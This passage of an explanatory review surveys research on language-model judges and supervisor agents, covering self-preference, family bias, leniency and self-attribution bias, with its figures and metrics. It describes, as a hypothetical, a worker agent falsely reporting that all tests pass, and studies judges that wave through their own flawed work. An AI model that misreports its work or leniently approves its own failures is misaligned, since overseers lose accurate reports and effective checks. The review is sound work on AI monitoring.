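# Self-preference and leniency in language models that judge the work of AI agents

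## What language model judges do and how their errors are measured

An *LLM judge* is a large language model (LLM) used to score, compare, accept or reject a piece of work. Developers use LLM judges to score chat answers, pick the better of two drafts, filter training data and, increasingly, approve work that other models did. They do this mostly because human graders are slow and expensive, and hand-written checks cover only the tasks they were written for. How much developers can rely on a judge depends a good deal on which mistakes they count.

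A *worker agent* is a language model that carries out a task with tools over many steps and then reports the result. For example, a worker might spend sixty steps moving a company's billing code to a new interface and end with the message "Done. All calls migrated, all tests pass." This message, its *work report*, goes to a *supervisor agent*, a language model that assigned the task and now has to decide whether to accept what the worker reports. The supervisor can accept the work, reject it, or first check it by opening the files and running the tests itself. If the worker ran the tests in only one of three folders, its claim that all tests pass is unsupported. A reader can discover this from the *trajectory*, the full record of what the worker observed, did and wrote down as its reasoning, but only by noticing that it contains no test runs for the other two folders.

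Judges of this kind are already in use. *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, by the AI developer Anthropic, describes a command in its coding tool, Claude Code, that keeps the model working until a condition set by the user is met. After each turn, a second, smaller model reads the condition and the conversation so far and returns "met", "not yet met" or "impossible". This second model can't call tools to open a file or rerun a test, so Anthropic advises users to write conditions that Claude's own output can demonstrate. Anthropic deliberately uses separate models for the work and the judging, but with the default settings on its own service the judge is Claude Haiku, which is from the same developer and model family as the worker.

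### What the judge receives and what it returns

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways a language model can judge chat answers. The judge can read two answers and pick one or declare a tie, score a single answer, or grade an answer with a reference solution beside it.

Agents produce more material for a judge to read, and a judge may receive only the work report, the trajectory, or the trajectory with screenshots. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which tests judges on agents that operate computers through the graphical interface, gave each judge the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, but no tools. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) draws its main distinction between judges limited to the material they receive and judges that can fetch missing evidence. *AJ-Bench*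 (2026) is a benchmark for the second kind, which have to inspect the state of the environment. In the billing example, a judge without tools could notice that the record contains no complete test run, but it would need tools to find out whether the tests would pass.

A language model judge returns a score, a choice between two pieces of work, or a yes or no. The yes or no may apply to the whole piece of work or to each criterion in a list, called a rubric. A supervisor ultimately needs a yes or no, so somebody must set a pass mark before a score such as 7 out of 10 can be used to approve work.

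### Three errors that look alike

If the supervisor accepts the false billing report, at least three different things may have gone wrong.

*Self-preference* is a language model judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other sources, and *same-family preference* extends this to outputs from models of the same developer or line. Neither is necessarily a mistake, since the favoured output may be better. *Harmful self-preference* occurs when the judge favours its own output even though it is objectively worse or wrong.

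The way an answer is presented may also affect the verdict. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) catalogues twelve judge biases, many of them of this kind, and tests for them by changing something that shouldn't matter and checking whether the verdict changes. The changes included padding an answer, adding an invented book citation, rewriting it in an emotional tone, and telling the judge that 90% of people prefer it.

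The judge may instead have accepted a claim of completion that the record does not support. A failed run that the agent declares complete is a *false success*. A judge can make this error even when the report is plainly written and comes from an unrelated model, because it relies on the statement "all tests pass" rather than on the tests themselves.

An experimenter can't tell from one wrong approval which of these three things happened, and all three may have. Separating them requires varying the author, the wording and the real outcome independently. The distinction also matters in practice, because using a judge from another developer would at best reduce favouritism and leave the other two problems in place.

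*Leniency*, accepting bad work more often than rejecting good work, can also look like self-preference, because a judge that wrongly passes its own failed work may do the same for every model's. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) accounts for this by dividing the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failed work by the rate at which it wrongly passes failed work from unrelated models. A hypothetical judge that wrongly passes 30% of both is lenient but has a ratio of 1, which means no self-preference. Another that wrongly passes 6% of its own failures and 2% of the others' has a ratio of 3, even though it passes far less bad work. The rates therefore matter more than the ratio when choosing a supervisor.

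Much of this vocabulary goes back to Zheng and colleagues, who named three biases in judges of chat assistants. *Position bias* is favouring an answer because of where it appears. When two very similar answers were swapped, GPT-4 kept to its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. *Verbosity bias* is favouring longer answers. Lists padded with rephrased copies of their own items fooled GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 in 91% of 23 trials, and GPT-4 in 9%. *Self-enhancement bias* is the older name for self-preference. Compared with human voters, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 a 25% higher one, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that their data could not settle whether the bias existed.

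Those numbers are out of date, and later sections report on current judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, reran nine of the twelve tests in Ye and colleagues' catalogue. These tests did not cover self-preference. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts from 2026 LLM judges beyond what chance would change, compared with 37 and 21 in 100 for two models of the 2024 generation. The newer judges penalize padding, but emotional tone and citations affect their verdicts at least as much as before.

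### Choosing between two answers and approving one

Researchers have mostly measured self-preference by comparison. The measure in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) is typical: the share of cases in which the judge, shown its own answer and another model's, picks its own. The supervisor with the billing report has one piece of work in front of it and no rival. (A supervisor that picks the best of several workers' attempts is making a comparison, and for it the comparative results are the relevant ones.)

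A judge could put every pair in the right order and still approve everything it sees, because comparing two items doesn't require deciding whether either one passes. A test made only of pairs would not detect this leniency. Sun and colleagues found a milder version of the problem when they had judges grade how well successful runs had gone. The judges ranked the runs more accurately than they scored them.

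Direct comparison can also exaggerate small preferences, because a judge that has to name a winner will decide on a preference too slight to show in a score. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini scored two sets of answers only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a ten-point scale, with no significant difference between the sets. The models still picked winners when comparing answers directly, and often picked a different one when asked again. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues rewrote the answer a judge had liked less to sound more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering. The rewrite reversed about 35% of the preferences from direct comparison and about 9% of those based on separate scores. On pairs designed to be equal in quality, separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, while judges comparing the two answers directly declared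 a tie in 2% to 7%.

Ye and colleagues had argued roughly the opposite, that scores given to a single answer, with no reference answer, vary with context and that comparing answers makes the judgments more stable. The measurements of Tripathi and colleagues are evidence against this, but they come from four open models of the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 generations, and today's judges may not show a gap of the same size.

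The most direct evidence on self-preference comes from Pombal and colleagues. They had the same judges assess answers to instructions that a program can verify (such as "no commas") in three ways: comparing answers, scoring them directly, and giving a yes or no on each instruction. Self-preference appeared in all three formats and was clearly strongest in comparison. They guess that seeing an opponent's answer alongside its own makes it easier for a judge to identify its own. The result is limited because they converted even the yes-or-no verdicts into rankings to put the formats on one scale, and because cost led them to leave the closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic out of the comparison and direct-score runs. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports a smaller check that found no self-preference when judges graded single answers against a rubric. Average scores for a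 judge's own answers and others' answers differed by 0.012 for one judge model and 0.003 for the other. But the check included only one model from each family, so it can't rule the bias out.

A bias found in comparisons is worth looking for in approvals too, but it may be much larger or smaller there.

### Success recall and fail recall

A judge that evaluates one piece of work at a time can reject work that succeeded or accept work that failed, and measuring both mistakes takes two numbers. *Success recall* is the share of successful work that the judge accepts (also called the true positive rate, or sensitivity). *Fail recall* is the share of failed work that it rejects (the true negative rate, or specificity). The table shows three hypothetical judges on the same 100 hypothetical runs, of which 90 succeeded and 10 failed.

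| Judge | Good runs accepted (of 90) | Failed runs rejected (of 10) | Accuracy | Success recall | Fail recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 0 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Even-handed | 81 | 9 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Strict | 72 | 10 | 82% | 80% | 100% |

The judge that accepts everything gets 90% of its verdicts right without reading a line. By accuracy it ties with the even-handed judge, which catches nine failures in ten, and beats the strict one, which catches them all. The arithmetic is simple. If *p* is the share of good work, then

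$$\text{accuracy} = p \times \text{success recall} + (1-p) \times \text{fail recall}$$

and at *p* = 0.9 fail recall contributes a tenth of the total. The better the workers, the less accuracy reveals about whether the judge would notice a failure.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case of the same problem, in which the rare class was answers that broke safety rules (8.3% of 1,000). One judge caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the harmless answers. Another caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has the higher accuracy, 90% to 85%, although it missed 43% of the violations. The paper recommends *balanced accuracy*, the average of the two recalls, which puts the first judge ahead, 0.81 to 0.75. In the table above, the judge that accepts everything would have a balanced accuracy of 50%, and each of the others would have 90%.

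Success recall and fail recall also determine how much a judge distorts comparisons between workers. The measured gap between two workers' success rates equals the true gap multiplied by Youden's *J*, which is success recall plus fail recall minus one. If two workers really succeed 90% and 70% of the time, the even-handed judge, which has a *J* of 0.8, would give them measured rates of 82% and 66%, a gap of 16 points instead of 20. The judge that accepts everything has a *J* of zero and would give both workers 100%.

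Accuracy can also mislead when most of the runs are failures. Sun and colleagues assembled a hard subset of runs, about 70% of them failures. The most accurate of 27 models reached 69.7% on it, about the same as a judge that rejected every run.

But balanced accuracy treats both mistakes as equally bad. A needless rejection means the billing team has to do a second run, whereas a false acceptance may put errors on customers' invoices. The two recalls are therefore worth checking separately. Even together, they don't give the probability that approved work is good, which also depends on how much of the incoming work was good.

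Calculating both recalls requires *ground truth*, the correct verdict, which researchers establish by running tests, inspecting the state of the environment or carefully annotating runs by hand. For OSReward, three annotators independently labelled each of the 1,019 trajectories and two senior reviewers settled disagreements, which took roughly 800 hours of human work. The annotators followed a debatable rule that even a correct answer counts as a failure if the agent did not obtain or verify it through the environment.

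Automatic checkers have a different problem, which is that they can mark successful runs as failures. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared the official rule-based checks of several web-agent benchmarks with the judgments of expert annotators, and the rules recognised only 55.9% of the runs that the experts counted as successes. Scoring a judge against such rules therefore counts some correct acceptances as leniency, so a low fail recall is hard to interpret without knowing whether people or rules labelled the runs as failures.

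## Experiments in which judges compare their own work with other models' work

A judge that picks its own answers more often than another model's isn't necessarily biased, because a stronger model should pick its own more often. If GPT-4 prefers its own answer to a weaker model's in 90% of pairs, the reason could be bias or good judgment. To tell which, researchers have compared judges' preferences with human votes, answer keys, other judges' scores and other models' mistakes. How much self-preference they find depends heavily on which comparison they use.

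### Human votes as the standard

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared judges with human voters. They took pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where people had voted for the better of two chatbot answers, and had eight of the competing models judge pairs that included their own answers. Their measure is

$$\text{bias} = P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{humans prefer own}) - P(\text{judge picks other} \mid \text{humans prefer other})$$

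which is the judge's agreement with people who liked its answer minus its agreement with people who liked the other one.

Two hypothetical judges, A and B, each see 20 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair their own. Voters prefer A's answer in 10 of its pairs. A agrees with 9 of those votes but with only 6 of the 10 votes for the other model, so its bias is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. B writes better answers, and voters prefer them in 16 pairs. B agrees with 12 of those votes and with 3 of the 4 votes for the other model, so its bias is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. Both judges picked their own answer 13 times out of 20, so they would look equally biased if we only counted those picks.

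GPT-4 had the largest bias of the eight models, 0.520. It agreed with 1,852 of the 1,960 votes for its own answers (94.5%) but with only 118 of the 278 votes for another model's answer (42.5%). Simply counting how often GPT-4 picked its own answer would hardly have shown this, since it did so in 90% of the pairs and the voters picked GPT-4's answer in 88%. Two open models, Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, also favoured their own answers, while three others undervalued theirs.

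The GPT-4 figure is probably too high, though, because the formula treats every human vote as correct. Suppose a model's answer really is better in 90 of 100 pairs and voters get one pair in ten wrong. The other answers then receive 18 votes, 9 deserved and 9 mistaken. If the model judged these pairs perfectly, it would agree with 9 of those 18 votes and with 81 of the 82 votes for its own answers, and the formula would give it a bias of 0.49. Voters preferred GPT-4 even more often than in this example, so mistaken votes could account for much of its 0.520. Some pairs may also have no correct vote. When a user wanted a list of blue items, GPT-4 first explained that it can't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 went straight to the list. The human voter preferred GPT-3.5's answer and GPT-4 preferred its own, which looks more like a difference in taste than a mistake by either.

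### Recognised text or predictable text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had already proposed a cause, namely that models favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model summarise news articles. In separate prompts, each model then had to choose the better of two summaries and to say which of the two it had written. The evidence for bias didn't come from human ratings. It came from the fact that the judges' scores didn't fit together: if two models each prefer their own summaries to the other's, at least one of them must be wrong. (This doesn't show which one.)

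GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. To test whether recognition drives preference, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own writing, using summaries of 500 articles, which raised their accuracy above 90%. Self-preference increased linearly with recognition across the fine-tuned models. As a control, they also trained models on unrelated properties of the summaries, such as length and vowel count, and these models followed the same line. They took this to mean that fine-tuning hadn't distorted the relationship. But a third factor that affects both scores could also explain the pattern, such as how decisively a model answers any question with two options, and fine-tuning on recognition did make the models more decisive.

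Panickssery and colleagues also tried false labels. On one of their two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to whichever summary was labeled as their own. On the other set, and for Llama 2, labels made no clear difference. Bias that comes from telling the judge who wrote something is closer to self-attribution bias, which the next section covers. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that a correlation doesn't prove their causal claim. The judges were also unreliable by current standards. Llama 2 reversed its preference in 89% of cases when the two summaries changed places, and even GPT-4 did so in 25%.

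Wataoka and colleagues offered a rival explanation based on *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model wrote it by choosing words it considered likely. They proposed that judges prefer predictable text regardless of who wrote it, and favor their own text because it is predictable to them.

To test this, the researchers sorted pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared how often judges and humans preferred each answer. Four of the six open models preferred the more predictable, lower-perplexity answer more strongly than humans did. The researchers then separated the pairs that contained the judge's own answer from those that didn't. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six judges made about the same choices in both groups, so authorship seemed to add little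 to the effect of predictability.

This is decent evidence about a few small models from 2023. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexity values for GPT-4, which showed by far the most bias. They later found the same preference for predictable text in Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, but had no human votes on those models' own answers.

Recognition and predictability could both explain self-preference, since a model may recognise its own text by its low perplexity. Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was related to a model's ability to identify its own output. However, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that self-preference vanished under blind judging when the judges assessed sets of story constraints, which have no writing style. The difference matters to a supervisor because an unrelated judge would solve the problem if the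 cause is recognition, but might still favour the worker's text if the cause is predictability and both models learned to write from similar material.

### Tasks with a right answer

Summaries and chat replies have no answer key, so it is hard to establish that a judge preferred a worse one. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, by Chen, Wei and colleagues, uses tasks that do have a key: 500 maths problems (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Chen and colleagues then concentrated on pairs in which exactly one answer was right, and calculated two figures:

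- The *legitimate self-preference ratio* is the share of a judge's votes for itself in which its own answer was the right one.
- The *harmful self-preference propensity* is how often the judge picked its own answer when that answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate ratio of 96.6% and a harmful propensity of 86%. Both figures can be high when the judge's own answer is usually the right one. For example, the judge's answer might be right in 95 of 100 pairs and the other model's in the remaining 5. If the judge votes for itself in 94 of the 95 and in 4 of the 5, then 94 of its 98 votes for itself are deserved, which gives a legitimate ratio of 96%. Its harmful propensity is 80%, because it chose its own answer in 4 of the 5 pairs where that answer was wrong.

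Strong models are therefore usually right when they prefer their own answers, which is good news for anyone using them to rank other models. The 86% figure matters more when a model supervises a copy of itself, because the review is meant to catch wrong work. Stronger models did worse on this measure for maths and knowledge questions, although they also gave fewer wrong answers. The trend was weaker for code.

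Chen and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. A simpler possibility is that a model that answered a maths problem wrongly doesn't know how to solve it, and so would have trouble judging anyone's answer to it. The harmful propensity counts only problems that the judge got wrong, so it measures judges on the problems they are likely to judge worst.

### Another model's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this possibility. They kept the question and the right answer, but replaced the judge's own wrong answer with a wrong answer from a different model. Self-preference is then the difference

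$$\Delta = P(\text{votes for own wrong answer}) - P(\text{votes for another model's wrong answer})$$

with both wrong answers competing against the same right one. If a judge is merely bad at the question, it should fall for both wrong answers equally often, and Δ should be about zero.

They reran four earlier experiments with this baseline, including those of Chen and colleagues and of Panickssery and colleagues, covering 37,448 comparisons in total. On average, 89.6% of the self-preference measured by the older method disappeared. In 44% of the experiments the remaining bias was zero or negative, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. For some individual results, the table gives the average probability (in percent) that the judge votes for the wrong or worse answer.

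| Judge | Task | Own answer | Another model's answer | Difference | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths (MATH500) | 54.1 | 34.1 | +20.0 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Maths (MATH500) | 21.4 | 25.2 | −3.8 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4 | 42.1 | +23.3 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge (MMLU) | 35.5 | 35.2 | +0.3 | 145 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Code (MBPP+) | 25.8 | 15.5 | +10.3 | 45 |
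| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 | 59 |

Results varied widely around the average. Larger models still tended to show more bias, and all five Qwen models kept a measurable preference for their own wrong answers to the knowledge questions. The results for summaries went the other way. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, two of the three models Panickssery and colleagues had used to make their case, voted for other models' inferior summaries *more* often than for their own. That result is less certain than the maths results because GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior. Some of the maths results rest on very few questions, since a strong model gives few wrong answers to study.

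Roytburg and colleagues matched the judge's wrong answers with other models' wrong answers, but the other models' answers may have been less convincing. They partly addressed this by repeating the analysis with only answers that made the same mistake as the judge, and again with only models about as capable as the judge. Both checks gave similar results with more uncertainty. The 10% that remains need not come from the judge recognizing its own work. A judge may find its own derivation convincing because it would take the same steps again, which is close to the perplexity explanation.

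This does not show that a model can safely review its own work. The baseline removes the part of the error that comes from the question being hard for the judge, which is appropriate in a study of favouritism. But a supervisor that runs on the same model as its worker will find the same questions hard, and the failed work it sees will come disproportionately from those questions. Llama 3.1 8B has almost no self-preference on knowledge questions by this measure, yet it still gives about 35% of its vote to a wrong answer.

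Pombal and colleagues turned the hidden tests of a programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench, into yes-or-no questions for judges. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass a failed test for its own code as for code by unrelated models. The ratio was 6 for GPT-oss-120B, an open model from the same developer, and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A plausible explanation is that GPT-5 can usually solve the problems other models fail, which helps it spot their errors, while its own code tends to fail on problems it has misunderstood. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference in their experiments persists after controls for difficulty, but the ratio of 20 does not include such a control. On simple instructions such as "no commas", GPT-5's ratio was 1.5, with a margin of error that included 1, which would mean no difference.

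### Answers of equal quality

Another way to keep differences in ability from affecting the measurement is to use only pairs of equally good answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged equal pairs that included its own answer, seeing each pair in both orders. The study counted a judgment as self-preference only if the model chose its own answer both times.

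This rate also needs a baseline, because some judges repeat their choices more often than others. Yang and colleagues therefore had each judge compare equal answers by two other models, designated one of the two as the target, and measured how often the judge picked the target both times. The bias is the rate for the judge's own answers minus the rate for the targets.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, an open model from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest bias, +0.307. It consistently chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest bias, −0.229, with 19.3% and 42.2%. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured the others' answers, and three had a bias close to zero, so the claim that language models prefer their own work was wrong for more than half of the models tested.

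The scores are rather rough for such a fine cutoff, however. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, more than twice the largest gap that counted as equal. (Averaging the two scores helps, and groupings by human experts agreed with the automatic ones on 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs.)

Yang and colleagues intended the subtraction to remove general preferences for a certain style, but it probably can't. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the target, so a preference for bulleted lists raises the rate for some targets, lowers it for others, and averages out. But if the judge's own answers are full of bulleted lists, the same preference raises the rate for its own answers every time. A judge with consistent preferences would therefore appear biased toward its own answers even if it didn't know which ones they were.

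### Preference for related models

Supervisors and workers are often different models from the same developer, so it matters whether judges also favour other models in their family. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou et al., 2025) used ratings by third-party judges to adjust for real differences in quality, and estimated how much a judge's scores favour itself and its family. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. Claude and GPT judges also gave higher scores to other models in their families. The effects were small, but so are the gaps between leading models. For instance, the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differed by only 0.02, about the size of the self-preference.

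Judges in *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark for child-safety risks, decide whether a response is unacceptable, which makes their task closer to approval. In a regression on 7,489 verdicts that controlled for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's responses, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were somewhat less likely to call a response from their own family unacceptable.

Many measurements of a judge's preference for its own model family also count the judge's own outputs. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, whether or not it could see the models' names. Answers from the judge's family had a similar advantage, but that figure includes the judge's own answers, so it can't show whether judges favour their relatives. Pombal and colleagues left the judge's own outputs out of their family ratio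 and still found a preference similar to the one for a judge's own work. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), large models judged smaller models from their own families. The Gemma judge gave its relative a win rate 3.8 percentage points higher than the other judges did, and the Llama judge gave its relative one 2.6 points higher, but the Qwen judge gave its relative one 2.8 points lower. Some models do seem to favour their relatives, usually modestly, but this shouldn't be assumed of every judge.

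### Work by agents

These experiments all used single answers. An agent's trajectory also contains tool results and user messages, so less of the text might be familiar to a judge.

*GAUGE* (2026) has judges score transcripts in which agents carry out tasks for simulated users. It uses a difference of differences to separate a judge's preference for its own model family from general generosity. Suppose Claude Opus 4.8 scores Claude agents 1 point higher than GPT-5.5 does, but scores other agents only 0.25 points higher. Opus being more generous to all agents can't explain the remaining 0.75 points. The measured difference was also 0.75 points, on a seven-point scale. With only two judges, it isn't clear whose bias this is, because GPT-5.5 marking Claude agents down would produce the same number. The ranking of the agents hardly depended on the judge. This is reassuring for a benchmark, but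 less so for a supervisor with a fixed pass mark, because 0.75 points can decide whether a piece of work passes.

In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges flagged fewer steps as containing errors when the agent came from their own model family, and none did so to a significant degree. The judges read customer-support and coding runs one step at a time, without seeing later steps, and said whether each step contained an error. The agents were GPT-oss-20B and Qwen3-235B. The judges were GPT-oss-120B, at low and at high reasoning effort, and Qwen3-235B itself.

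This test is weakened by the fact that the agents weren't equally good. All the judges found more errors in GPT-oss-20B's customer-support runs than in the Qwen agent's, so a GPT judge's leniency towards it could have gone unnoticed. Comparing the judges on those runs helps to check for this. Qwen3 raised 34% more flags against the GPT agent than against the Qwen agent (117 and 87), and GPT-oss-120B at high effort raised 39% more (218 and 157). If the judges favoured their own families, Qwen3 should have had the larger gap. At low effort, GPT-oss-120B raised only 6% more (219 and 206), which could be slight leniency towards its own family, but human annotators rejected 180 of those 425 flags as unfounded.

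More importantly for a supervisor, the annotators checked only the errors that a judge had flagged. They didn't count the errors that the judges missed, so *Counsel* doesn't measure leniency. Because of this gap, and because it covers only two model families, *Counsel* is weak evidence that family preference is absent from agent work.

Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, did find a preference. Seven models handled complaints from simulated customers, and four of those models also judged the conversations on a five-point scale. Because some judges score higher than others, Ng and colleagues converted each judge's scores to standard deviations above or below that judge's average. A judge's preference for an agent is the converted score it gave that agent minus the average converted score the other three judges gave the same agent.

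Every judge favoured its own conversations most, by 0.27 standard deviations for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.19 for Qwen3-32B, 0.15 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.09 for GPT-5. In each case the favoured agent was the same model as the judge, although Ng and colleagues describe the result as a preference for the judge's own model family. The only other agents from a judge's family were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. GPT-5 gave GPT-4o no significant advantage and scored GPT-4o mini lower than the other judges did. DeepSeek's preference for GPT-5, at 0.13, was nearly as large as its preference for itself.

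None of this changed the top of the ranking. All four judges put GPT-5 first, DeepSeek second and Qwen third. Llama, the judge with the strongest self-preference, still ranked itself fifth of seven.

GPT-5 thus had the smallest self-preference in complaint handling and by far the largest in Pombal and colleagues' programming tests. Both results can be true because the studies used different measures. Ng and colleagues measured an average shift over all conversations, good and bad, whereas Pombal and colleagues looked only at failed tests and divided one error rate by another. GPT-5 judges code accurately, so its error rate on unrelated models' work is small, and dividing by a small number can make a modest excess look huge. A judge could also easily be fair on average but poor at noticing its own failures, which the average shift in complaint handling wouldn't reveal.

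The complaint results also have no answer key, so each judge is compared with three other language models. If Llama favours a style of handling complaints that Llama agents happen to use, the result is the same as if it favoured its own work. The calculation would also count it as bias if GPT-5 correctly rated its own conversations higher than the other judges did. Human raters could help with this second problem, but the effect of a shared style is harder to remove, because in all of these comparisons the text changes whenever the author does.

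## Experiments that keep the work fixed and change what the judge is told

Researchers can give the judge the same piece of work twice and change only its context, such as its place in the conversation or the name of its author. They then don't need to adjust for differences in quality or style, because neither can explain a change in the verdict.

A language model may give different verdicts when asked the same thing twice, so experimenters need many repetitions to tell whether a changed verdict came from what the judge was told. Even then, the change shows only that something irrelevant influenced the judge, not which verdict was right. A judge that rejects too much good work becomes more accurate if something makes it more lenient, and experimenters can detect this only by comparing its verdicts with ground truth.

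### Work in the judge's own earlier turn

After a coding agent writes a patch (a set of changes to a program), a user or an automatic script can ask it in the same conversation, "Is this correct?" This way of checking takes the least computation, because the model can reuse much of what it has already computed for the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same model gives the same verdict when shown the patch in a new conversation, and found that it often doesn't. They call the difference *self-attribution bias*, meaning that a model rates the same work more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own earlier output.

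Their test of correctness used SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software projects. They gave a model the bug report and the relevant files and had it write a patch. The project's own tests then showed whether the patch worked. The model rated the patch out of ten in one of three arrangements:

- *New conversation.* The user's message contains the patch, describes it as a proposed fix and names no author.
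- *Same turn.* One request asks the model to write the patch and rate it, so both appear in a single reply.
- *Previous turn.* The patch stands in the conversation as the model's last reply, and the user then asks for a rating.

The model rates its own patch in all three arrangements, including the new conversation, where nothing tells it who wrote the patch. This avoids the problem that Roytburg and colleagues raised about earlier work. A model that misunderstood the bug will probably misjudge its own patch too, but it should do so equally in every arrangement.

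Khullar and colleagues used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated patches that passed the tests from patches that failed. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting half. Random ratings give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in the previous turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn.

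AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it wouldn't have changed if every patch had gained a point. It fell because failing patches gained more than passing ones. If the pass mark were 7, for example, a failing patch might get a 5 in a new conversation but a 7 in the model's own turn, while a passing patch stayed at 9. The judge would then approve both, so its fail recall would drop and its success recall would stay the same. In a reviewer, this is more harmful than a drop in success recall.

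These figures describe one judge, which the paper identifies as Claude Sonnet 4 in the text but as GPT-5, rating its own code, in the plot's caption. The full study covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and all of them showed the bias in some settings but not in others. An AUROC of 0.99 is remarkably high for a judge that reads a patch without running it, so the drop is probably a better guide than the starting level to what would happen with other code.

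Khullar and colleagues then changed which model wrote the patch. Developers can insert text into a conversation as an earlier reply from the model, even if the model never wrote it. When the researchers inserted another model's patch this way, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. Across combinations of judge and author, ratings were inflated mostly when both were the same model.

In these coding tests, the bias appeared only when the model had written the patch itself and the patch was presented in the model's own turn. This rules out the explanation that a follow-up question sounds milder than a request in a new conversation, because a milder question would also raise the ratings of other models' patches. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own answers in some way. Predictability, the rival explanation from the self-preference experiments, could also account for the bias, because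 a model's own patch is a more likely continuation of the conversation than another model's patch.

The usual way of testing judges could miss this leniency. Developers usually test a judge on a stored collection of work, much of it by other models, because they can label the collection once and reuse it. In that test, the judge above would have separated good patches from bad ones almost perfectly, whichever turn they appeared in. A developer might use those results to choose a pass mark, then deploy the model to review its own patches, where it would pass more bad patches than the developer expected.

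Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the security of code, and found no consistent effect on the bias. Their other security results went in the same direction as those on correctness. Models rated unsafe code and unsafe tool actions as less risky when these were presented as their own, and were more willing to approve them. Very large changes in ratings were uncommon, but most were towards leniency.

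Results were more mixed outside code and tool use. In one test, the ten models rated the harmfulness of essays they had not written. In one version, the essays appeared in the judge's own turn, as if it had written them. This made three models more lenient on average, Claude 3.5 Haiku the most, by 0.74 points. The other seven became harsher, including Gemma 3 27B, by 2.42 points. Putting a text in the judge's own turn can therefore make the judge harsher as well as more lenient, at least when the judge didn't write the text.

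The coding tasks were also short. The model wrote its patch in a single step and rated it immediately or one turn later. In a long agent run, the work might be dozens of turns back or survive only in a summary. Khullar and colleagues didn't test such runs, so the size of the bias in them is unknown.

### Labels that name the author

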